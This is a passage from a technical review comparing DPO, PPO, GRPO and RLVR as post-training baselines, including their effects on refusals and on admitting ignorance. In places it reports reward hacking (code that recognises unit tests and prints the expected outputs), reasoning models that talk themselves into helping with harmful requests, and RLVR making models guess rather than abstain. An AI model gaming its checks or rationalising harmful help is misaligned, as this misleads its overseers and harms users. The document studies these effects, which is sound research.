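They also prove more generally that any policy PPO finds, using a reward model that fits the data as well as possible, also minimises the DPO loss, but that DPO has other minimisers PPO would never find. Real language models give every answer at least a tiny probability, so in practice the effect is a matter of degree. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model overrated such answers too, but PPO samples answers during training, so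 its KL penalty applies to any answers the model starts to produce, whereas the DPO loss involves only the answers in the dataset.

The weakness matters most when the preference dataset contains answers unlike the model's own. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions, then trained it with either DPO or PPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and safety. An evaluation model rated 41.6% of the model's answers as safe before this training, 55.4% after DPO and 99.5% after PPO. Running SFT on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the share of safe answers after DPO to 71.8%.

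Iterated DPO did much better on safety, reaching a safety rate of 99.9% after four rounds. In each round, the model wrote new answers, a reward model labelled them, and DPO trained the model on them. But the final model's answers were not very helpful, scoring −2.96 for helpfulness compared with the PPO model's 1.69.

### Getting PPO to work

PPO's results depended heavily on its settings. Xu and colleagues trained CodeLlama-34B on APPS, a set of programming problems, and counted how many introductory problems it solved within five attempts. They added three changes to a basic version of PPO, one after another.

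| Model | Introductory problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting model (SFT) | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0% |
| + advantages rescaled within each batch | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% |
| + reference model that slowly follows the policy | 44.4% |

The last change loosens the KL penalty. A researcher who tested only the basic version of PPO would have reported that it halves a model's programming ability, and almost any method that uses less compute would have beaten it.

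With all three changes PPO won nearly everywhere. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30% of the time, with ties making up the rest. Against iterated DPO the figures were 36% and 28%. The most lopsided result was on CodeContest, a set of harder programming problems. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO 22.4%, iterated DPO 3.2% and plain DPO none at all. (Each model could write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten.)

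That zero looks more like the result of a failed run than of DPO itself, since the model had begun to write meaningless fragments of code. Xu and colleagues also improved PPO component by component on these programming tasks, while most of their work on DPO went into its data. The programming rewards came from test cases, not human preferences, so PPO's biggest wins in the best-known defence of PPO-based RLHF came from what people now call RLVR.

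### Data and reward models

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept the same starting model, Tülu 2 13B, and varied almost everything else. This SFT model averaged 56.8 across tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Training it with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets gave averages from 51.5 to 61.0, and three of the datasets made the model worse. The best dataset was a version of UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that rates each answer separately on several qualities.

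They then ran both DPO and PPO on each of five datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, a small difference compared with the 9.5-point range between datasets. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

PPO also led by 2.3 points in safety, but that lead came entirely from one dataset. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where volunteers compare models, cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods were within a point of each other, and DPO was slightly ahead on three. So PPO limited the damage from the Chatbot Arena data, but these results give little reason to think it makes models safer in general.

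The PPO baseline also changed with the reward model and the prompts. With UltraFeedback, DPO scored 61.0, compared with 62.2 for PPO with a 13B reward model and 62.8 for PPO with a 70B reward model. DPO therefore achieved 78% of PPO's gain with the 13B reward model and 70% of its gain with the 70B one.

Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison on a model built from Llama 3 8B, whose average score started at 61.3. DPO raised it to 64.1, while PPO raised it to 64.9 with an 8B reward model and 65.8 with a 70B one. One sentence in the paper says DPO was ahead here, but the paper's table shows PPO ahead. When they added more maths and coding prompts to the setup with the 70B reward model, the average fell to 58.9, below the starting model. PPO's scores on this one model span almost seven points, so readers can't tell from the label "PPO-based RLHF" alone whether DPO was compared with a strong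 baseline or a broken one.

Unlike offline DPO, PPO can train on prompts for which nobody has collected preferences, because a reward model can score any answer. Ivison and colleagues raised the Tülu model's GSM8K score from 46% to 62% by using prompts from the GSM8K training set and a large reward model. Other algorithms can get the same advantage by generating and scoring new answers.

### The same loss, online and offline

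PPO differs from offline DPO in its loss, its use of a separate reward model and its training on newly generated answers, so we can't tell from comparing the two which difference matters. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss for online and offline training. This was IPO, a close relative of DPO with a squared error.

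The offline version trained on a fixed set of comparisons. The online version sampled pairs of answers from the model during training, and a preference model picked the better one. That preference model was trained on the same comparisons, so the online version used no extra human judgements.

At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training still generally gave better answers on all four datasets, and its best result was always higher. This was true even though Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version. But they didn't match the two on compute, and online training uses more.

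Neither the variety nor the quality of the offline answers convincingly explained the gap between online and offline training, and larger models didn't remove it. Models trained offline were better at picking the preferred answer from a pair but worse at writing good answers. Filling the offline dataset with answers close to what the starting model would write did help, and this resembles the first step of online training.

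Lanchantin and colleagues included that remedy from the beginning. Their offline DPO used answers written by the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is a better version of DPO than training on a borrowed dataset. They then varied the refresh interval, s. For the checkable task, they used maths problems from NuminaMath and had a program check the answers. Each DPO pair combined a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. For the open-ended task, they used real users' requests from WildChat, and an 8B reward model picked the best and worst answers for each pair.

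AlpacaEval, one of their chat tests, measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answer to a reference answer, with a correction for length. They used two judges.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
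| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

On MATH500, offline DPO recovered 59% of GRPO's gain and 56% of online DPO's. The choice of online baseline hardly matters there, because GRPO and online DPO are 0.6 points apart and the standard errors are above one point. On AlpacaEval with the older judge, offline DPO recovered 54% of GRPO's gain but 46% of online DPO's.

The judge made a bigger difference than the algorithm. With GPT-4o as the judge, offline DPO recovered only 27% of GRPO's gain on AlpacaEval and 24% of online DPO's. The training was the same for both judges, so a statement such as "DPO gets half of the benefit of online training" is true only with the other judge.

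The size of the chat gains is uncertain because the reward model favours long answers and the online models learned to write more. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when they chose which version of each model to test, and AlpacaEval also corrects for it. The reward model and the judges may still share other preferences that people don't have. The maths results don't have this problem, and offline DPO is well behind there too.

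Training didn't have to be fully online to get the benefit. On MATH500, refreshing the answers every 100 updates gave 58.9, as good as refreshing them after every update. Training at that interval was too unstable on the chat task, but intervals of 5 and 10 worked about as well there as fully online DPO. Semi-online training still has to generate answers, but many machines can do so in parallel without waiting for the latest update, which makes the expensive baseline easier to run.

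The main evidence that online training doesn't explain the whole gap between DPO and PPO comes from Xu and colleagues, whose iterated DPO used fresh answers and still fell far behind PPO on helpfulness and code. Part of the reason may be that it refreshed the answers only a few times. Another may be that on APPS, when none of the model's own programs was correct, the preferred answer came from the dataset, which brings back the mismatch that fresh answers are supposed to remove. I find that explanation plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing well-tuned PPO with online DPO on those tasks. Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO, not PPO.

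### Training on both kinds of reward

Lanchantin and colleagues also used online DPO to train on maths and chat together, with the checker scoring the maths and the reward model scoring the chat.

| Online DPO training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
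| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat alone lowered the model's MATH500 score by 12.4 points, and training on chat after maths erased the entire gain from the maths training. Training on both at once kept nearly all of the maths gain and did slightly better on chat than chat training alone. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the chat tests contain some maths and code, so a checkable reward helps with them too.

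The high chat scores in the two-stage runs are harder to interpret because those runs had more training. The chat-only model saw 1,000 different prompts, while the chat stage after maths used 100,000 samples. The order of the stages still matters a great deal for the comparison with DPO. An online baseline that ends with chat training does very well on AlpacaEval and very badly on MATH500, so a study that reports only one of these tests can make offline DPO look much worse or much better than it is. A baseline in which the model reasons before a preference reward scores its reply may be even stronger.

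### Model size, marking and the choice of loss

One of the many proposed changes to the DPO loss might in principle close the gap with online training. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested 20 versions of DPO, including the original, with five runs each on a 1.5B-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, as part of a study of about 240 training runs. After a correction for 19 comparisons, none of the variants was significantly better than the original on GSM8K. Only SimPO, which drops the reference model and divides by answer length, differed significantly, scoring 11.5 points lower.

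Li found no version significantly better than plain DPO, but some may still be better. Plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across its five runs, and even a 4.1-point lead for a version called ORPO was not statistically significant. Li also used each version's default settings. The result still supports using plain DPO as the standard cheap method, since no alternative has been shown to be better, but a larger study might find a modest improvement.

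The main comparison used eight algorithms, and the rankings changed with model size.

| Training | GSM8K, 1.5B model | GSM8K, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| Online RL (a version of GRPO) | 58.0 | not run |

At 1.5B, DPO recovered 67% of online reinforcement learning's gain and SFT recovered 86%. At 7B, SFT barely improved the model and SimPO went from last to first. The most important result for this comparison, an online run at 7B, is missing, so we can't tell whether DPO's eight-point gain at that size is most of what online reinforcement learning would have achieved or only a small part.

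The 7B runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA probably doesn't explain the reversal, since it and full training gave similar scores at 3B, but Li couldn't run full training at 7B to check.

Answer formatting explains more of the gap between SimPO and SFT. GSM8K can be marked strictly, with credit only for answers in the expected format, or flexibly, with credit for the right number wherever it appears. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% under flexible marking. At 7B, switching from strict to flexible marking lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points, to about 80.9%, and raises SFT's by 3.9 points, to about 80.3%. SimPO's lead shrinks from 9.4 points to about 0.6, so most of it came from formatting.

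Li found that the spread between methods at 1.5B was 19.3 points on GSM8K, but only 0.54 on the harder MATH test and 0.47 on general tests of reasoning and common sense. All of the training problems came from GSM8K, and no method moved the general average more than 0.3 points from the starting model. The small spread therefore mostly means that the training had no effect on those tests. It doesn't show that the choice of algorithm would be unimportant for a model trained on general conversation.

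Online training can also fail, so a study that uses an online baseline still has to show that the baseline was trained successfully. Two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2% on GSM8K at 1.5B, the second far below the starting model, although both scores come from early checkpoints. The successful version took about six times as long to train as SFT.

Model size also affected how GRPO and DPO compared on written reasoning. Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5 models from 1.5B to 14B on school maths. DPO was more accurate at 1.5B and 3B, but GRPO was well ahead at 7B, with 72.0% against 43.5%. At 14B the accuracies were 75.5% and 74.0%, a difference of three questions out of 200, but a judge model rated GRPO's reasoning at 0.748 and DPO's at 0.576.

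These tests don't directly measure whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. The judge rated coherence and correctness, and another test checked agreement with a reference explanation. A model could do well on both with a tidy explanation that it didn't use to reach its answer. The two methods also had different training data, and GRPO's reward covered format and correctness, so Mohammadi and colleagues compared two training setups more than two algorithms. Both methods did worse at 3B than at 1.5B, which suggests that the shared settings were a poor fit for some model sizes.

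On small models that have already had instruction tuning, PPO may produce hardly any gain for DPO to recover. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three models of 3B to 4B parameters with six algorithms and tested them on MT-Bench, where a judge scores conversations out of ten. PPO beat DPO by 0.24 points on SmolLM3 but lost by 0.22 on Llama 3.2 and by 0.02 on Qwen3. PPO changed no model's score by more than about 0.1 points. On Qwen3, PPO gained 0.02 points and DPO gained 0.04, so DPO recovered 200% of PPO's gain, but a gain that small is almost certainly noise.

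The models differed more in their activations. Sinha and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these activations to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. On Llama and Qwen, this became harder after DPO but stayed about the same after PPO. They didn't test whether the change affects behaviour, so it isn't yet a reason to prefer PPO. But two models with equal chat scores may not be interchangeable for researchers who plan to monitor or steer their activations.

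### When PPO itself is still needed

GRPO or online DPO can usually stand in for PPO if online training is what matters. Direct comparisons of PPO and GRPO mostly support this. In *AgentArk*, a 2026 study of distilling multi-agent systems, the two algorithms used the same reward model for reasoning steps and scored within 0.7 points of each other on every test, with PPO usually slightly ahead. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports rewards of 0.567 for PPO and 0.575 for GRPO with a 3B model on an arithmetic puzzle.

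PPO has a real advantage when training batches are small. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared the two algorithms in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Their explanation starts from the direction of each update. PPO's critic makes the updates less noisy, but its errors can also push them in a slightly wrong direction. If c measures how well the average update points the right way, ν measures the noise and B is the number of answers in a batch, the expected match with the ideal direction is roughly

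$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Larger batches shrink the noise term but can't raise the match above c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. With 100 answers per batch, PPO's match is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.45. With 1,600 answers, PPO's is 0.78 and GRPO's is 0.89. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 430 answers per batch.

The language-model results followed this pattern. In maths, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, while GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 or more. On long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 using about a quarter of the compute (91 GPU-hours against 342). At the largest batch size, GRPO reached the same score as PPO with 18% to 29% less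 compute.

Wei and colleagues helped these PPO runs by training the critic in advance and giving it reference solutions or grading tests that the policy couldn't see, which isn't possible for most open-ended requests. The terminal results also come from only one training run per setting. And critics may work less well than the usual argument for PPO assumes. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that they can tell good answers from bad ones but fail to track how a single answer's chance of success changes as the model writes it. PPO is supposed to supply this information, which GRPO lacks.

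PPO therefore belongs in a comparison when each attempt is long and compute-intensive and researchers can run only small batches. It is also needed when researchers make a claim about PPO specifically, for instance that a new version of DPO closes the gap that Xu and colleagues reported. For most other questions about DPO and human preferences, GRPO or online DPO is an adequate baseline if it uses the same starting model and preference data, and a good reward model. Researchers should always report the starting model's score next to the baseline's so that readers can spot a failed run, like the one that lowered CodeLlama's score from 38.6% to 18.0%.

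## Does reinforcement learning on checkable tasks keep a model aligned?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't train for alignment. A program that checks maths answers gives a correct answer the same reward whether it is polite or rude, and nobody runs it on requests for help with a crime. An RLVR model could still be a reasonable aligned baseline if the training preserves whatever alignment the starting model had.

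Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks (RLVR) mostly seems to preserve a model's refusal of harmful requests. It usually damages refusal much less than supervised fine-tuning on a reasoning model's written solutions, which is the method developers used to make most of the models in the well-known studies of lost safety. However, RLVR makes models clearly worse at admitting ignorance unless the reward covers it.

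### When success and safety go together

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for how much RLVR changes safety. The derivation assumes that a model answers a prompt by first picking a path r (roughly, a line of reasoning) and then writing out the tokens. For a given prompt, each path has a fixed chance g(r) of producing a correct answer and a fixed chance s(r) of producing a safe one.

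Their version of RLVR includes a KL penalty with weight β, as in RLHF. The policy that best trades correct answers against this penalty is

$$p^*(r) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r)\, e^{\,g(r)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where p_ref(r) is the starting model's probability of path r and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the optimal policy from the DPO derivation, with the chance of success in place of the reward. Write w(r) for the factor e^{g(r)/β}. The change in expected safety is then

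$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}.$$

The covariance is negative when the more successful paths tend to be less safe, and in that case safety falls. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. (Cho and colleagues present the right-hand side as an upper limit on the size of the change, but their proof shows that the two sides are equal.)

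Suppose a prompt has two equally likely paths, one that always succeeds and one that never does, and β is 1. Training raises the successful path's probability from 50% to 73%. If both paths are 90% safe, training leaves the model 90% safe. If the successful path is 60% safe and the other is 100% safe, the model's safety falls from 80% to about 71%.

Cho and colleagues also prove that, even without independence, safety can't change by more than the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of how far the new policy is from the old one. This limit is loose, allowing a change of 46 percentage points in the example where safety falls by 9. It gets looser as β shrinks, and their training runs used a β of 0.001 or less. At that value, the optimal policy takes the successful path almost every time and safety falls to 60%, while the limit allows a change of 100 points, so it rules nothing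 out. Their runs stopped early, so the models probably never got close to this optimum.

### Harmful prompts and gameable rewards

The formula applies to one prompt at a time and assumes that training found the best policy for that prompt. Maths training sets don't contain requests for bomb-making instructions, so training never computes the reward or the KL penalty on such requests. Cho and colleagues suggest that the reward there is effectively zero, which would give every path the same success and make the covariance vanish. But the model's behaviour on these requests depends on how changes to its shared parameters carry over from maths, which the theorem doesn't cover.

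Like RLVR, SFT on maths solutions doesn't involve harmful prompts, yet it often makes models less safe. So the absence of harmful prompts can't be what protects an RLVR model.

Independence can also fail on the training tasks themselves. A model might pass a set of unit tests by writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected outputs. Its most successful paths would then include dishonest ones, and training would favour them. (Anthropic has studied how far that kind of cheating spreads to other behaviour.)

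In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a judge model rewarded gpt-oss-20b for helpful answers to harmful requests, but only when the requests were rewritten as maths problems. Halfway through training, gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of these rewritten requests. This wasn't RLVR, because the reward came from a judge, but the covariance formula still predicts the result because the harmful answers were the ones that earned the reward.

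### Six RLVR models and two imitators

Cho and colleagues tested six RLVR models and two SFT models, all from the Qwen2.5 family. The SFT models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, were trained on written reasoning traces. Each model answered 1,418 prompts, of which 1,000 came from a broad dataset called BeaverTails and the rest from four datasets covering hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and general harmful questions. A classifier labelled each answer as harmful or not. Cho and colleagues compared each trained model with its own starting model, so that differences between starting models would cancel out.

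Pooling the five datasets gives the rates below. A dash marks runs without a clear before-and-after maths score.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers, before → after | MATH500, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, maths | 26.0% → 28.6% | 64.6 → 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (GRPO) | 59.8% → 51.0% | 63.6 → 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% → 39.4% | – |
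| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% → 15.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 14.5% → 16.9% | 77.2 → 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 9.8% → 13.8% | 81.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% → 25.0% | 81.6 → 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% → 44.1% | 81.6 → 91.6 |

On average, RLVR lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while SFT raised it by 24.8. But RLVR's whole decrease comes from the two runs that started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model that gave harmful answers 60% of the time before training. In the other four runs, the rate rose by an average of 2.4 points. On BeaverTails alone, RLVR raised the 32B model's rate from 9.9% to 15.7%, an increase of several times the standard error.

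A bigger problem with the comparison at 32B is that the RLVR model hardly improved at maths. It gained 0.6 points on MATH500 and got one more answer right out of 30 on AIME 2024. OpenThinker gained 11.6 points on MATH500 and went from 4 correct AIME answers to 18. A training run that barely changes a model's maths will probably barely change its refusals too, whatever the algorithm.

The run from Qwen2.5-7B is more informative. The model gained 13.6 points on MATH500, and its rate of harmful answers rose by only 2.6 points. But Qwen2.5-7B is a pretrained model, so it had less alignment to lose. Cho and colleagues don't report the case that matters most for an aligned baseline, where RLVR makes a safety-trained model much better at reasoning.

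### Why reinforcement learning may disturb a model less

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with SFT at similar performance on the new task, which the 32B comparison did not control for. Reinforcement learning still preserved the model's earlier abilities much better than SFT.

Their explanation is that many different policies can solve a new task, and online reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does, because it samples the model's own answers and makes the good ones more likely. SFT pulls the model towards text that something else wrote, which may be very far away. The distance between the trained and starting models, measured as KL divergence on the new task, accounts for nearly all of the variation in forgetting (Lambert gives R² = 0.96).

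*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports the same pattern across many released models. Models trained by reinforcement learning on maths kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning often lost them.

Both results concern abilities, not refusals. But they explain Cho and colleagues' ranking better than the covariance formula does because, unlike the formula, they distinguish RLVR from SFT. They also suggest that RLVR's advantage isn't guaranteed, because a long run with almost no KL penalty could move a model far from where it started.

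### How developers made the models that lost their safety

Several studies have found that reasoning training makes models less safe, an effect often called reasoning-induced misalignment. Whether a study is evidence about RLVR depends on how its models were trained. *Distilled* reasoning models learn by SFT on another model's written solutions. DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, for example, are Qwen and Llama models trained to imitate R1, so results about them mainly show the effects of imitation.

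R1 doesn't test RLVR alone either, because its last stage also trained it to be helpful and harmless. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rates the finished model's built-in safety as moderate and similar to GPT-4o's.

*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained eight models by SFT on worked maths solutions. After training on GSM8K, the share of harmful requests that the models helped with rose by about five percentage points on average. The share hardly changed in a control experiment where the models were given the same contexts but only had to copy information from them.

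The style of the solutions used for training made a large difference to safety. Yan and colleagues had a language model edit a set of long solutions to add lazy habits, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess instead of testing it. All eight models became less safe after training on these solutions. Five of the eight became safer after training on solutions edited to remove such habits. Qwen3-4B became 22 points less safe with the habits added and 6 points safer with them removed.

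Even when models are trained to imitate reasoning traces, the effect doesn't always appear. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that after training on 10,000 distilled traces, harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.3% to 25.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. Runs with a 14B Qwen model, Gemma and Ministral did not meet the paper's criterion, which requires safety to fall while reasoning holds steady. The two models that met it scored about the same as before on hard science and maths questions, which suggests that imitating the traces, rather than reasoning better, made them less safe.

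*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) reports the largest effect. Its nine reasoning models had harmful answer rates of 60% to 95% on the StrongREJECT test, compared with under 5% for the models it lists as their starting points. In their chains of thought, the models often made up excuses for the user, for instance that someone asking how to steal credit card details might be a security professional. In over 85% of such cases, the model had first correctly identified the request as harmful. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that harmful and harmless requests could still be told apart almost perfectly from their models' activations after training, even though the models refused harmful requests less often.

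Five of Yong and Bach's nine models had only SFT. They list two as trained by reinforcement learning alone, but according to a footnote, one of these, NVIDIA's Nemotron, started from an R1-Distill model. The other, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, had reinforcement learning on maths and no SFT on traces. It comes from the same research that found RL-trained models keep their other abilities.

UniReason is the strongest evidence that RLVR weakens refusals, but there are two reasons for caution. Yong and Bach use a strict standard, counting an answer as harmful if it contains even one useful detail. They also give UniReason's starting model only as "Qwen3". If the reinforcement learning began from the pretrained version, the model was never very safe, and the training didn't cause the gap. Repeating the test on the exact starting checkpoint would settle whether it did.

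Writing out its reasoning can also make a model less safe, with no change in training. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, which went through Alibaba's full reasoning-RL pipeline, helped with 7.6% of harmful requests when it answered without a chain of thought and 23.1% with one. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports increases of only 1.7 to 9.1 points in four smaller Qwen3 models. A safety comparison with a reasoning model therefore has to specify whether the model used a chain of thought.

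### The Olmo 3 checkpoints

Olmo 3 lets us compare the training stages more directly, because Ai2 released checkpoints from several training routes that start from the same pretrained model. The Instruct and Think versions both go through SFT and DPO and end with RLVR, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). The RL-Zero versions skip SFT and DPO and apply reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model (*Olmo 3* (2025)). Latif and colleagues measured how often the 7B checkpoints gave harmful assistance in their final answers on two safety tests.

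| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| RL-Zero, maths | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from SFT. Reinforcement learning on maths alone left the model about as harmful as the pretrained one, a little better on one test and a little worse on the other. This fits the idea that RLVR mostly preserves the alignment a model already has, because a pretrained model has little to preserve.

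For the other RL-Zero versions, the rate on SORRY-Bench was 10.3% after training on instruction following, 25.7% after code and 55.7% after general tasks. These are large changes in both directions, so we can't conclude that RLVR leaves safety unchanged, at least for models without earlier safety training. Latif and colleagues warn that the versions differ in data and objectives and that the results don't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

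The gap between Think and Instruct can't simply be attributed to reasoning either, because Instruct also trained on reasoning traces before its own SFT stage. Ai2 gave both models this training because it improved performance on maths and code.

### Admitting ignorance

The covariance argument predicts that reinforcement learning will make a model less honest even on the training tasks. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing right, guessing gets an average reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" gets nothing. Training therefore makes the paths that admit ignorance rarer.

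Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Before and after training, they gave the models problems with no answer, for example because a necessary number was missing, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. On one set of such problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The rate fell for all four models.

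Tülu 3 provides a second direct test because its developers released versions from before and after the RLVR stage. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used more than 35,000 unanswerable questions to measure how often models decline to give a definite answer when they should. SFT and DPO mostly improved Tülu 3's abstention, but RLVR then made it worse. The same happened at 70B.

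Their best-known figure, an average drop of 24% after reasoning training, comes from two distilled models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, so it shouldn't be cited as an effect of RLVR. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also covers several studies in which reasoning models made things up more often than other models. Released reasoning models have usually had several kinds of training, so such comparisons can't show which stage is responsible.

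Imitation and RLVR both make models less honest, but the damage to refusals comes mainly from imitation. This is probably because RLVR directly penalises admitting ignorance but neither rewards nor penalises refusals.

Changing the reward largely fixes the problem. Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then gave that answer on 85% of the unanswerable problems, compared with 8% after ordinary training. Its score on MATH-500 stayed at 72%, but its score fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a small set of competition problems. Mistakes in the data may explain part of these drops, since manual checks found that about 13% of the supposedly unanswerable problems weren't valid. The smallest model, with 1.5B parameters, barely improved until unanswerable problems made up 30%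 of the data.

Song and colleagues also report that the habit carried over to factual questions. The same model answered "I don't know" to 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after ordinary training. But nearly all the answerable questions they tested were maths. A model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%, so this result doesn't show that the model can distinguish factual questions it can answer from those it can't.

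*Abstain-R1* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that also rewards a useful clarification of what is missing. During training, the model got better at abstaining, clarifying and answering answerable questions. So RLVR can teach this part of honesty if a program can check it. Readers can't tell from the phrase "RLVR baseline" alone whether the reward included this behavior.

### What an RLVR-only baseline can support

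A model trained only by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a good baseline for comparing accuracy. If a cheap method and RLVR start from the same model, the difference in their maths or coding scores shows how much accuracy a developer gives up by choosing the cheap method. Comparing the RLVR model with the starting model also shows whether RLVR had side effects, such as fewer refusals or more guessing.

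Comparing a cheap method with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks (RLVR) can't show that the method aligns a model well enough, because RLVR may improve safety very little. RLVR on maths reduced pretrained Olmo 3's harmful answers on SORRY-Bench from 39.0% to 35.1%. The Instruct checkpoint after SFT, at 3.0%, would have recovered 923% of that gain. Starting from a safety-trained model doesn't help, because RLVR can make it less safe, as happened to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the share recovered is meaningless when there is no gain to recover.

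Using raw scores avoids the absurd percentages, but the comparison is still weak. A safe RLVR model's safety comes mostly from earlier training, so a cheap method may match it only because it started from the same model. On unanswerable maths problems, a method that changed nothing would even beat RLVR, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct admitted ignorance 30% of the time before RLVR and 8% afterwards.

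## What changes when the baseline combines reasoning with a preference reward?

RLVR teaches a model to reason but rewards only correctness, while ordinary RLHF rewards answers people like but doesn't teach the model to think first. Bhaskar and colleagues combined the two in a hybrid recipe they call reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking. The model writes a chain of thought z and then an answer y, as in RLVR, and a preference reward model r scores the answer, as in RLHF:

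$$\begin{aligned}
\text{RLHF:}\quad & \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\\
\text{RLVR:}\quad & \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z,y}\,[\,\mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}\,]\\
\text{Hybrid:}\quad & \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z,y}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]
\end{aligned}$$

The hybrid's reward depends only on the answer y, but training still changes the chain of thought z, because chains that lead to high-scoring answers become more probable. When Bhaskar and colleagues had the reward model score the chain of thought as well, one model's average over seven tests fell from 42.1 to 36.4.

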